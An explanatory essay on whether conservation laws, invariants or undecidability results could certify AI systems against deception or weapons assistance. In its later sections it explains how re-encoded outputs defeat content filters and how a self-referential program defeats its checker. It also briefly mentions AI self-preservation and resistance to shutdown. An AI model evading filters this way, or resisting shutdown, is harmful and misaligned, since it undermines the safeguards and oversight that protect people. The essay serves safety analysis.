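# Could a conservation law rule out dangerous AI behavior?

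## What a conservation law can forbid, and what it needs in order to do so

A conservation law is a rule of physics that the total amount of some quantity in an isolated system never changes. Energy and electric charge are both conserved. These laws are useful partly because they rule things out. A machine that did useful work forever without fuel would have to create energy, so it cannot exist, and an engineer can reject a design for one without examining how it works. The British patent office rejects applications for perpetual motion machines because they contradict well-established physical laws.

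A proof of that kind would be useful for AI, because developers learn much of what a system will do by testing it, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. If conservation of some quantity ruled out deception, or help with building weapons, as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, a developer could show before release that the system would never do these things.

### Why not simply look inside?

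The direct way to rule out a behavior is to understand a machine's parts and show that no combination of them produces that behavior. This is hard with a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. It consists of many simple units, called neurons, and a training process sets the strengths of the connections between them. Programmers don't set those strengths by hand or know in advance what any one neuron will do.

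Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this work, describes two limitations. First, an explanation may identify a computation that contributes to a behavior but miss others, which makes it hard to tell whether the first is sufficient. Second, the analysis scales poorly. Most methods for tracing a "circuit" through a network explain its choice of one token (a word or piece of a word), while complex behaviors unfold over long stretches of text. The review considers these open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but still sees a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing approaches give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level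 abilities.

Some researchers are more hopeful. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published an essay blaming the apparent opacity of networks largely on bad tools. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a preliminary estimate near 90%, with 2% to 4% unexplained. That estimate counts the two directions in which a neuron's activity can swing as separate items. The technical paper behind these numbers had yet to appear.

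Even if the numbers are correct, they are not a guarantee. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can be sure of getting a complete picture this way. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

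Conservation laws offer a way around this because they don't require a model of the parts. Einstein (1919) classed thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, as one of the "principle-theories." In such theories, physicists start from a general fact of experience, in this case that perpetual motion is impossible, and deduce conditions that every process must meet. In a letter comparing the methods of thermodynamics and relativity, Einstein wrote, "Therein lies their certainty but also their limitation." An engineer can deduce from energy conservation that a perpetual motion machine will stop, but not when it will stop or which bearing will fail first.

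### Energy

A conserved quantity is determined by a system's state and stays the same however the system changes, as long as the system is isolated. Energy is conserved, and it is also additive, so the energy of a whole equals the sum of the energies of its parts. Temperature is not additive. For example, a liter of water at 20 °C poured into another liter at 20 °C gives two liters at 20 °C.

In *Conservation of Energy*, a chapter of his introductory lectures, the physicist Richard Feynman explained the idea with a child who has 28 indestructible blocks. Every evening his mother counts them and finds 28. One day she counts 26, and finds the other two outside an open window. Another day there are 30, because a visiting friend left some of his own. Then the boy forbids her to open his toy box. She knows that the empty box weighs 16 ounces and each block weighs 3, so she weighs the box, subtracts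 16 and divides by 3. When blocks start to disappear into dirty bathwater, she uses the water level, which started at 6 inches and rises a quarter of an inch per block. Suppose she can see 20 blocks, the box weighs 31 ounces and the water stands at 6¾ inches. Then the box holds 5 blocks and the bath holds 3, and the total is 28.

The mother can know that the toy box does not contain six blocks without opening it, because the count is additive and she has a formula for every hiding place. She also has to watch the window, since blocks can enter or leave the room. The law she can use is therefore a balance, in which the change in the number of blocks inside equals the number that came in minus the number that went out. Feynman made the same point about energy, but warned that the analogy breaks down in one respect, because with energy there are no blocks, only formulas for calculating a number.

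Feynman then showed how far such a law can reach. Take two machines that each lower a one-pound weight by one foot to raise a three-pound weight. One is reversible, meaning it can also run backward. Suppose the other raises the three pounds higher. Run that machine first, then let the heavy weight drop to the height the reversible machine would have reached, and collect the work this yields. Now run the reversible machine backward, which lowers the heavy weight the rest of the way and lifts the one-pound weight to where it began. Both machines are back where they started with work left over, which is perpetual motion. If perpetual motion is impossible, no machine of any design can raise the weight higher than the reversible one does, and Feynman could conclude this "without looking at the interior mechanism." He told his students that the reasoning was beautiful but might not hold in nature,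 and that only experiment could settle the question, as it has in the law's favor.

The same reasoning disposes of the water wheel that is to lift its own water. In the inventor's drawing, 100 kg of water falls 10 m over a wheel, the wheel drives a pump, the pump returns the water to the upper tank, and whatever power remains grinds corn. The energy that the falling water gives up is its mass times the strength of gravity times the height:

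100 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 10 m = 9,810 joules.

Lifting the water back takes the same 9,810 joules, so even without friction no energy is left to grind the corn. A real mill also loses energy to friction. If the wheel and pump lose a fifth of it, the remaining 7,848 joules can raise only 80 kg, and 20 kg stays at the bottom. After ten rounds, fewer than 11 kg are still circulating. The limit holds for any bucket shape or type of pump, so an inventor cannot get around it with a better pump.

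He could answer it by letting rain fill the upper tank. The mill would then grind corn for as long as the rain lasted without breaking any law, because energy would be coming in from outside. Every conservation argument depends on what enters or leaves the system, and this matters for AI because real systems constantly exchange energy, data and tools with their surroundings.

In a 1918 paper, Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a physical system's action (the quantity from which its equations of motion follow) has a corresponding conserved quantity. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws of physics do not change over time. Anyone who wants a similar law for software has to find such a symmetry in it or design the software to conserve the chosen quantity.

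### Entropy and the chessboard

A machine can conserve energy and still be impossible. Suppose a ship draws heat from the sea, turns all of it into motion and needs no fuel. It conserves energy, since every joule of work comes from a joule of heat. But it would lower the total entropy of the ship and the sea, and the entropy of an isolated system can never fall. Entropy is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread out among the parts of a system. Taking 1,000 joules of heat out of seawater at 290 kelvin (17 °C) lowers the water's entropy by 1,000 ÷ 290, or about 3.4 joules per kelvin. Work carries no entropy, so turning the heat into work does not make up for that loss.

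Entropy is additive, like energy, but it is not conserved. In an isolated system it can rise but not fall, so it forbids changes in one direction only. An entropy argument cannot prove that a hot cup of coffee won't go cold, for example. Forbidding one direction may be enough to rule out a harm, provided it is the right direction, because a supply that can shrink but never grow limits everything that draws on it.

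An invariant is more general still. It is any property that, once true of a system, stays true through every step the system can take. It need not be a quantity. In an example Feynman also used, a chess bishop that starts on a red square will be on a red square after any number of moves.

A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 shows how an invariant can rule out an outcome. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighboring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? There are far too many arrangements to try them all. But opposite corners have the same color, so the cut board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so however many are placed, the uncovered squares of one color outnumber those of the other by two. A full covering would require that difference to be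 zero, so it is impossible.

This proof is a small example of a certificate, a checkable proof that a system can never reach a stated kind of outcome. A certificate built on an invariant always shows that the invariant holds at the start, that every permitted step preserves it, and that the unwanted outcome would violate it. For this proof, a reader can check all three claims in a minute without knowing how the player, whether a child or a supercomputer, chooses where to put the dominoes.

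Passing the color test, however, does not prove that a covering exists. The two neighbors of a corner square have the same color. Removing both, along with two squares of the other color elsewhere on the board, leaves 30 squares of each color. The covering is still impossible, because the corner square has no neighbor left to share a domino with. An invariant can show that an outcome is impossible, but an outcome consistent with the invariant may or may not be possible.

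### The resource argument

Proposals to certify AI systems by limiting some quantity share one form of argument:

1. The system has at most an amount B of some resource.
2. The harm cannot happen without more than B of that resource.
3. Therefore the harm cannot happen.

The second line is the necessity premise. For the mill, B is 9,810 joules, and the premise is that lifting the water back up and also grinding corn takes more than that.

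Conservation lets a measurement made now limit what a system can do later. If energy could appear from nowhere, measuring the energy in a tank in the morning would not limit how much it could release in the afternoon. A quantity that can only decrease works equally well. When there are several systems, additivity also helps. Suppose a harm takes 100 units of a resource and each of five systems holds 30. No single system can cause the harm, but together they hold 150, so certifying each one separately does not show that the group is safe. If the quantity is additive, an inspector can add up the holdings and limit the total.

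Conservation does not help establish the second line. Physicists know how much energy it takes to lift water because they have a formula that experiments confirm. For an AI harm, someone has to find out how much of the resource the harm requires and consider every way of causing it, including ways that use something else instead. For example, limiting a power station's coal does not limit its electricity output if it can also burn gas.

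A limit can also block harmless work. A cap of 5,000 joules would stop the mill from lifting 100 kg of water by 10 m, but it would stop a farmer from doing the same to water his fields. When harmless work needs as much of the resource as the harm does, a limit low enough to prevent the harm prevents the harmless work too, so the certificate is sound but close to useless.

### Deception and weapons assistance

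We can test this argument on deception, in which an AI system leads somebody to believe something false, and on weapons assistance, in which a system's answers bring somebody closer to making, for instance, a biological weapon. A certificate for either harm needs a harm predicate, a rule for deciding whether a given situation counts as that harm. Perpetual motion has a clear one that an observer with a ruler can apply: the machine is back in its original condition, nothing came in from outside, and a weight is higher than it was.

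Deception and weapons assistance depend on meaning. "The valve is open" and "The valve is shut" have the same length and take the same energy to display, but if the valve is shut, only the first can mislead the operator. Deceptiveness is a semantic property, one that depends on what an output or program means or does and not on its form alone. By contrast, the potential energy of a stone on a shelf doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

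Whether a sentence is true or a text is dangerous also depends on context. The sentence "The valve is open" may be true at noon and false an hour later. A page on growing a dangerous bacterium is routine in a vaccine laboratory but could help a person planning an attack. The system that produced the page may be unable to tell which of them is reading it.

How much a model's answer helps someone depends on what would have happened without it. A model that repeats the first chapter of a textbook to someone who owns the book has barely helped him, but the same words might save another person months. To measure the help, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the answer, which cannot be observed. Energy requires no such comparison, because the energy of a raised weight depends on where the weight is now, not on the path it took or what would otherwise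 have happened to it.

These features make it unlikely that anyone will find a quantity of deception that adds up and stays constant as energy does. They alone don't defeat the resource argument, because the resource can be something the harm requires rather than the harm itself. Grinding corn is a human purpose that appears in no equation of physics, but it takes energy whatever the miller intends, which is enough for the proof to work. A harm that depends on meaning might likewise require something measurable. For weapons assistance, one candidate is the information that passes from the model to the user, measured as mutual information (how much, in bits, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another). Anyone proposing a limit on that information would then have to show that nobody could do the harm with less.

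## Quantities that neural networks do conserve: energy and the constants of training

A computer running a neural network obeys conservation of energy, like any physical machine. Energy might therefore be the conserved quantity that a certificate needs, in which case nobody would have to invent one for software.

Fagan (2026) tries to build on this idea in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence in terms of physical processes constrained by conservation laws, and argues that this leads to a notion of safety "independent of substrate, architecture, representation, or programmed semantics." If that notion covered deception or weapons assistance, it would no longer matter that those harms depend on meaning.

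### Intelligence as work per unit of information

Fagan defines the intelligence of a system, written χ, as a ratio:

χ = W ÷ I

W is the useful work the system does on its surroundings. I is the information it irreversibly destroys in the process, for example by overwriting a memory cell so that nobody can recover the old contents. He measures information in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A system has a high χ if it does a lot of useful work while destroying little information.

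For W, Fagan compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had stayed passive, so W is not simply an amount of energy. To judge a particular task, he keeps only the part of the difference that serves the goal, which someone outside the system has to choose. A program that transfers rent to a landlord and one that transfers the same sum to a thief can both do goal-directed work, so only the choice of goal distinguishes them.

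His main safety result concerns systems that damage themselves. A system that destroys internal structure it needs, such as part of its memory, has to rebuild it to keep working at the same rate. Each rebuilt distinction adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to I, while W stays the same. Suppose a system does 1,000 joules of work and destroys a million nats. If it also had to rebuild 100,000 distinctions, it would destroy about 1,069,000 nats for the same work, and its χ would be about 6% lower.

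This result ranks systems by efficiency and does not show that any behavior is impossible. Fagan concludes that physics biases intelligent systems toward preserving themselves, which does not protect the people around them and should not reassure anyone worried about a system that resists shutdown. He grants that systems that preserve themselves indefinitely are the harder cases, and for those he adds maximum rates of work and information destruction. He imposes these limits rather than deriving them from a conservation law, and he does not propose that software enforce them. He also recommends "symbiotic" coupling, in which people and machines support each other's stability, but his definition does not mention whether what the machine tells people is true.

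So the theory excludes neither deception nor weapons assistance, and one of Fagan's simulations helps explain why. In it, two machines had to identify a signal's frequency. One used oscillators that fall into step with the signal, and the other used a digital counter that kept resetting its memory. Both answered every trial correctly, but the oscillators had a χ about a thousand times higher. The ratio therefore depends on how a machine computes as well as on what it answers. It also cannot guarantee correct answers, because swapping the labels on the oscillators' outputs would make the answers wrong without changing the physics inside.

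### Two replies with the same energy bill

Energy is a simpler candidate than χ. It is conserved and additive, and anyone can measure it with a meter. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy that computing requires.

Erasing a memory cell leaves it at 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum heat per bit is

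1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, enough for at most about 1.25 × 10²⁷ erasures. The limit holds for any chip design that erases bits at that temperature. Real chips use many thousands of times more energy per operation.

Suppose a patient asks about a medicine for which two tablets a day is the correct dose and ten is dangerous. The replies "Take two tablets a day." and "Take ten tablets a day." each have 23 characters, or 184 bits at 8 bits per character, so erasing either one takes at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Producing them also takes nearly the same energy, because a typical language model does the same number of multiplications for each token, whatever the token is. A sensitive meter might detect a small difference, because a chip's power draw varies slightly with the digits it handles, but that difference would depend on the digits,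 not on how the reply affects the patient.

The necessity premise of the resource argument fails because the dangerous reply does not need more energy than the safe one. Any energy cap low enough to block the dangerous reply also blocks the safe one.

Capping a computer's energy use also doesn't limit the energy released by events the computer sets off. Fagan acknowledges that flipping a single bit can trigger a large automated control action. If a message persuades an operator to open a dam, the energy comes from the water behind the dam. Energy is conserved throughout, but the computer's electricity meter measures only the energy used to produce the message.

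### Limits on speed and force

Energy limits are more useful when the harm is mechanical. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes hardware that limits the speed, force and reach of an AI system with a body, whatever its software does. Young compares this to a circuit breaker, which trips because of the current and cannot be "convinced" or "tricked." The proposal follows from Young's argument that no written specification of harm can be complete. So far it is a conceptual framework, and no device has been tested.

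The resource argument can work for a robot arm. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg carries 20 joules at 2 meters per second but only about 0.3 joules at 0.25 meters per second. Engineers can measure how much energy an impact needs to break a bone. If a speed limiter in the motor keeps the arm's energy well below that amount, the arm cannot break a bone by hitting it, even if someone has taken over the software.

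The guarantee covers only energy from the motor. A slow arm could still nudge a 1 kg flowerpot off a balcony 20 meters up, and gravity would give it about 196 joules by the time it landed. Limiting the arm's reach would help by keeping it away from the balcony. The designer has to account for outside sources of energy, as with the rain that filled the mill's upper tank.

A robot can also do harm with very little force, for example by handing a peanut cookie to a child with a peanut allergy. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google's AI models for robots, separates "physical action safety," which covers things like contact forces and workspace boundaries, from "semantic action safety," which means respecting safety constraints in open, unstructured environments. The developers drew on records of real injuries to test their models on safety questions, and tried to improve the answers with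 written principles and further training. The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* claims that current work keeps robots from bumping into people, which it describes as a solved problem, but leaves the model's decisions unguarded.

### Proof against a superintelligence

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue more generally in *Provably safe systems* that no system, however intelligent, can do what mathematics or physics forbids. They propose writing safety requirements as mathematical statements and building machines that act only when given a proof that the action meets those requirements. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. The AI could remain opaque, because checking a proof does not require understanding the system that produced it.

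In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) said he meant provable in the strong sense that the harm is impossible "according to the laws of physics." His examples were hacking the nuclear codes and creating a designer pandemic. No law of physics forbids either. A virus that could cause a pandemic is a possible arrangement of readily available atoms. The impossibility has to come from the machines people build and the rules those machines enforce.

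Physics can help rule out some dangerous AI behavior. For example, Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Suppose an attacker tries to read an encrypted file by testing every possible 256-bit key, and the computer erases at least one bit per attempt. There are about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ keys, so at room temperature the search needs at least 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is the Sun's output over about 3 × 10²² years. No amount of intelligence makes that search feasible. By comparison, a kilowatt-hour would at best be enough to try every key of about 90 bits.

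That is a real certificate, but it covers only one method of attack. It assumes that the computer erases bits at room temperature, and Landauer's bound sets no minimum for reversible computation. It also assumes that the attacker must try the keys. If the cipher has a flaw, or a clerk gives the key to a caller posing as IT staff, the attacker needs almost no energy. The necessity premise therefore holds for trying every key but not for reading the file.

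Critics of the wider proposal object that a proof applies to a mathematical model, while the harm happens in the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal checking tool on part of the landing computer's design. The tool checked every legal input and established that the design was free of errors, but not that the parachute would open or that no transistor would burn out.

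The gap is wider for biology. Proving that a DNA sequence cannot hurt anyone requires an accurate account of what the sequence would do in a human body, which has roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Supporters reply that AI is rapidly improving at proving theorems and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Both points make it easier to derive conclusions from premises, but they don't make the premises true. A stronger theorem prover given a poor model of the body will prove things about the poor model. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach looks most promising where engineers build the whole system, as with software or a lock, and least promising where they would first have to describe a person.

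### A number that training cannot change

Neural networks also have conserved quantities that are unrelated to physical energy and arise from training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on the training data. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Theorists often study an idealized version called gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights change smoothly.

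The simplest interesting case has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. The loss depends on the weights only through their product ab. Write g for the rate at which the loss rises as ab increases. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate g × b when a increases and g × a when b increases. Gradient flow moves each weight the opposite way:

da/dt = −g × b

db/dt = −g × a

The rate of change of a² − b² is therefore

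2a × (−g × b) − 2b × (−g × a) = 0.

The two terms cancel whatever g is. The training data affect only g, so a² − b² keeps its starting value on any data.

This fits the pattern of Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. Doubling a and halving b leaves their product unchanged, as does any other rescaling of this kind, so the network has a continuous symmetry. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, credit Kunin and colleagues (2021), among others, with deriving conservation laws for training from such symmetries. Nguyen and Montúfar also show that symmetries and conservation laws correspond less closely here than in physics. A two-layer linear network with eight weights has at least four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. One of the symmetries, a rotation, produces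 no new law.

The value of a² − b² does not determine what a network computes. It is 3 for both a = 2, b = 1 and a = 2, b = −1, but the first network computes 2x and the second computes −2x. If a positive output meant "safe to proceed" and a negative one meant "stop," the two networks would give opposite answers for every nonzero input.

A single training run can turn one into the other. This happens if training starts at (2, 1) and uses one example, in which the correct output for x = 1 is −2. The weight b falls from 1 through 0 to −1, while a falls from 2 to about 1.73 and then returns to 2. The network now gives the opposite answers, although a² − b² stays at 3 throughout training.

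No other smooth conservation law would distinguish (2, 1) from (2, −1). Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, count a quantity as a conservation law only if it stays constant on every possible dataset, and use this same small network as an example. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, prove that any smooth law for this network must be constant along each connected piece of the curve a² − b² = 3. The curve has two pieces, one where a > 0 and one where a < 0. Both points lie on the piece where a > 0, so any smooth law has the same value at both.

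A conserved quantity can have different values for two networks that behave identically. The weights (a, b) = (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both compute 2x, but they lie on separate pieces of the curve a² − b² = 3. Training preserves the quantity that equals (a² − b²)² when a > |b|, −(a² − b²)² when −a > |b|, and zero otherwise. This quantity is 9 at (2, 1) and −9 at (−2, −1).

The same reasoning applies to networks of any size. If gradient flow on some dataset would turn a harmless network into a harmful one, then every quantity conserved on all datasets has the same value for both. A certificate would need to depend on what the network has learned from its data, but these quantities stay the same whatever the data. A quantity conserved on only one dataset could be more informative, but an inspector would need to know the data, and somebody could always train the network further on something else.

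### Conservation in larger networks

Large networks often have many more conserved quantities than the toy example, but some don't. Marcotte and colleagues show that the previously known laws are the only independent ones for two-layer linear networks and for some networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes the laws for deep linear networks, each of which compares the weights of neighboring layers. In *Keep the Momentum* (2024), Marcotte's group later found laws for training with momentum, in which each step carries over some of the previous one.

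Tran and colleagues extend the analysis to the components of current language models. They find that a standard block using the GELU or SiLU activation function conserves nothing but trivial constants. Switching to SwiGLU, a variant common in large models, adds one conserved quantity per hidden unit, equal to the squared length of one set of the unit's weights minus the squared length of another. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different words, conserves comparable differences between its weight matrices. These results are for single blocks, and the proofs do not easily extend to networks with many layers and normalization between them. All these laws concern the relative sizes and alignment of weights, and gaining one by switching from SiLU to SwiGLU does not make a model more honest.

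The laws hold only approximately in real training, which takes steps of finite size. In the toy example, one step of size s multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − s²g². If the weights start at (2, 1), the target is −2, and the loss is half the squared error, then g is 4. With s = 0.01, the first step moves the weights to (1.96, 0.92), and a² − b² drops from 3 to 2.9952. Halving the step size cuts the error per step to a quarter, but covering the same distance then takes about twice as many steps.

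Tran and colleagues tested larger models, including Qwen-3 language models and image classifiers, with ten random starts in each setting. The drift stayed within the theoretical pattern, growing with the number of steps and the square of the step size. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies a case where the idealization fails, in which training uses steps close to the largest that keep it stable.

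Developers usually freeze a network's weights once training ends. Every number calculated from the weights alone then stays constant, whether the network is dangerous or safe. A designer can also build in a symmetry, for instance so that rotating a picture never changes its label, but would first have to express the desired behavior as a transformation of the input.

### What a power cap limits

Energy is the only conserved quantity here that an operator could usefully cap. Suppose a data center uses 1,000 joules per reply. A one-megawatt supply lets it produce 1,000 replies a second, or 86.4 million a day. A 10-kilowatt cap cuts this to 864,000 a day, so a fraud scheme that depends on sending ten million personalized messages a day can no longer run from that site. Some harms require volume or speed, and limiting power limits those harms. Caps on computing power rest on similar reasoning.

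The figure of 1,000 joules depends on the equipment, however, and more efficient equipment would lower it. Only Landauer's bound holds for every machine that erases bits, and it is far too loose to help. At room temperature, 10 kilowatts could power up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ erasures a second. If a 500-character reply required erasing only its own 4,000 bits, 10 kilowatts would be enough for nearly 10²¹ replies a second. An inspector who wants a useful cap therefore has to know how efficient the chips are and keep checking as they improve.

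Even an exact cap would apply equally to every kind of reply. An operator with enough power for one reply a day could use it to generate a soup recipe or instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium.

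## Harmful text: the arguments that no fixed test can capture meaning

Energy does not separate harmful text from harmless text, so a test that does has to depend on what the words mean. For a certificate, the test would also have to be right every time. Computer scientists have offered three arguments that no test can always be right, based on the theory of computation, on codes and on information theory. All three rule out less than they seem to.

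### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given semantic property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A semantic property depends only on what a program outputs for each input. "Never prints the word arsenic" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not.

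The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will ever print "arsenic." Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "never prints it," the program prints it. If the verdict is "prints it," the program prints "hello" and stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

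This proof holds even when harm is defined precisely. Anyone can see whether "arsenic" is on the screen, but no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will display the word.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI systems. They assume that somebody has turned human values into a "judge," a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true or false. They ask whether a given system will satisfy the judge on every input. An AI system is a program, so by the theorem no algorithm can answer this for every system. They note that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, had used a similar construction for the question of whether a system will harm humans.

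The theorem also applies to what a model writes. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a provider that wants to stop a language model from producing malware. Whether code is malware depends on what it does when it runs, so no filter can correctly classify every program a model might write.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students that, because of Rice's theorem, guarantees for content moderation and "aligned" AI can never be total. That is correct for a guarantee that must cover arbitrary programs, but a certificate only has to cover one program.

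### Proofs about one program

A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" never prints "arsenic," and anyone who reads it can prove this. Tiling puzzles show the same contrast between easy single cases and a general problem that no algorithm can solve. In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can tell, for every set of square tiles with colored edges, whether copies of them can cover an infinite floor with matching edges, but Max Black's chessboard puzzle is still easy to settle.

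Melo and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and recommend building systems out of parts with proven properties instead of testing finished systems. In their simplest design, the judge checks each output. The system sends the output if the judge approves it, and otherwise sends a stock reply that the judge is known to approve. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, every reply satisfies the judge, even if an enemy wrote the model. They later published the work under a more hopeful title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

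The design needs a harm predicate, a program that tests whether something is harmful. Melo and colleagues concede that defining this predicate is the main practical difficulty. Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from enforcing it, but neither the theorem nor the wrapper helps anyone write it.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but not one that certifies a program only when it finds a proof and otherwise reports "don't know." Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show that such a checker still fails to certify some harmless programs. They describe a program that runs the checker on its own code, enters a forbidden "harmful" state if the verdict is "harmless," and otherwise stops. A checker that never errs cannot call this program harmless, because the program would then enter the harmful state.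 The program therefore stops and is harmless. A person who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines, but the checker has to report "don't know."

The gap matters little to a developer if the program being certified never runs its own checker. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their results describe the worst case and that a checker could still handle a vast number of programs. They add, more speculatively, that systems with general-purpose abilities might plausibly run their own checkers.

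### Finite, but too many to check

Rice's theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs and outputs of limited length. An algorithm can always answer a question about a finite number of cases by checking each one.

The number of cases is the problem. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs exactly 1,000 tokens long is

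100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A computer checking a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a full check takes roughly 2⁸⁰ steps, which they consider tractable. At one step per input, 2⁸⁰ steps would cover every input of up to four tokens.

Agents bring back the original difficulty. Melo and colleagues point out that a model that always finishes its answer can still run inside a loop that never ends, so the judge may never receive a final output. They propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

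A proof, however, can cover every case at once. A program that prints "even" or "odd" depending on the length of its input has at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a reader can still see from its code that it will never print "arsenic." But nobody knows a comparably short argument about the billions of weights in a language model.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that Melo and colleagues' restriction to machines that halt does not go far enough. He accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can settle, for every safety property, whether it holds across all possible finite configurations. Even for one fixed system, the check can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem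 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

He also considers systems that rewrite themselves. If the rewriting is unrestricted, under certain conditions no algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. The proof uses Rice's theorem again, this time applied to the property of staying safe.

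A developer who releases one model with frozen weights on known hardware needs neither of those general guarantees. If the system changes, the developer could allow only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita calls such measures sacrifices because they give up unrestricted self-modification, speed or exactness. That seems right, but a developer may be glad to give up unrestricted self-modification. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a more measured view despite its title, concluding that the computational limits make a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use unlikely, but do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

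### Meaning that survives re-encoding

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a result that would also hold for texts of limited length, so they used codes instead of programs. A reversible re-encoding is a rule that replaces each possible text with another and never gives two texts the same replacement, so anyone who knows the rule can undo it. A harmful text remains harmful after re-encoding if its reader can recover the original. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require that a filter forbidding a text also forbid every re-encoded version the reader can decode.

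They prove that if the reader might know any possible re-encoding, and the model can carry out any re-encoding the reader requests, a consistent filter must permit either every text or none.

An example with four possible messages, A, B, C and D, shows why. Suppose the filter forbids A and permits B. One of the re-encodings swaps A and B, so a reader who knows about the swap and receives B will recover A. By the consistency rule, the filter must also forbid B. The same argument applies to C and D, so a filter that forbids one message must forbid all four. The same proof works for longer lists, because some re-encoding always swaps a forbidden text with a permitted one.

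This is an argument from symmetry. A filter can divide four messages into permitted and forbidden in 16 ways, and there are 24 ways to rearrange the messages. Only two of the 16 divisions, permitting everything and forbidding everything, stay the same under all 24 rearrangements. If the swap of A and B were the only re-encoding to worry about, the eight divisions that treat A and B alike would be consistent. Unlike the symmetries in Noether's theorem, the symmetry here is so large that any filter it leaves unchanged must give every text the same verdict.

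The theorem applies to judgments based on the output alone. A filter that sees only B cannot determine whether B is meant literally or is a re-encoded A. A provider who also sees the user's request and the model's working has more evidence, and Glukhov and colleagues do not claim to prove that filtering inputs is impossible. But they argue that Rice's theorem applies again when requests are written as programs. They also note that models may make mistakes when following complicated instructions, although tools such as code interpreters reduce these mistakes.

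A more serious weakness is that the proof counts every re-encoding, including ones that nobody could use. Unless a soup recipe already carries dangerous instructions in some hidden form, a rule that turns it into those instructions has to contain most of them itself, so a reader who has the rule learns almost nothing dangerous from the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognize that real attackers usually wouldn't know in advance which texts are permitted and would need a rule that works for any text. Requiring a filter to treat all texts alike because some conceivable rule could turn one into another is therefore too strict. A better measure of harm would be how much the reader learns from the message. One candidate is mutual information, which reversible re-encoding leaves unchanged.

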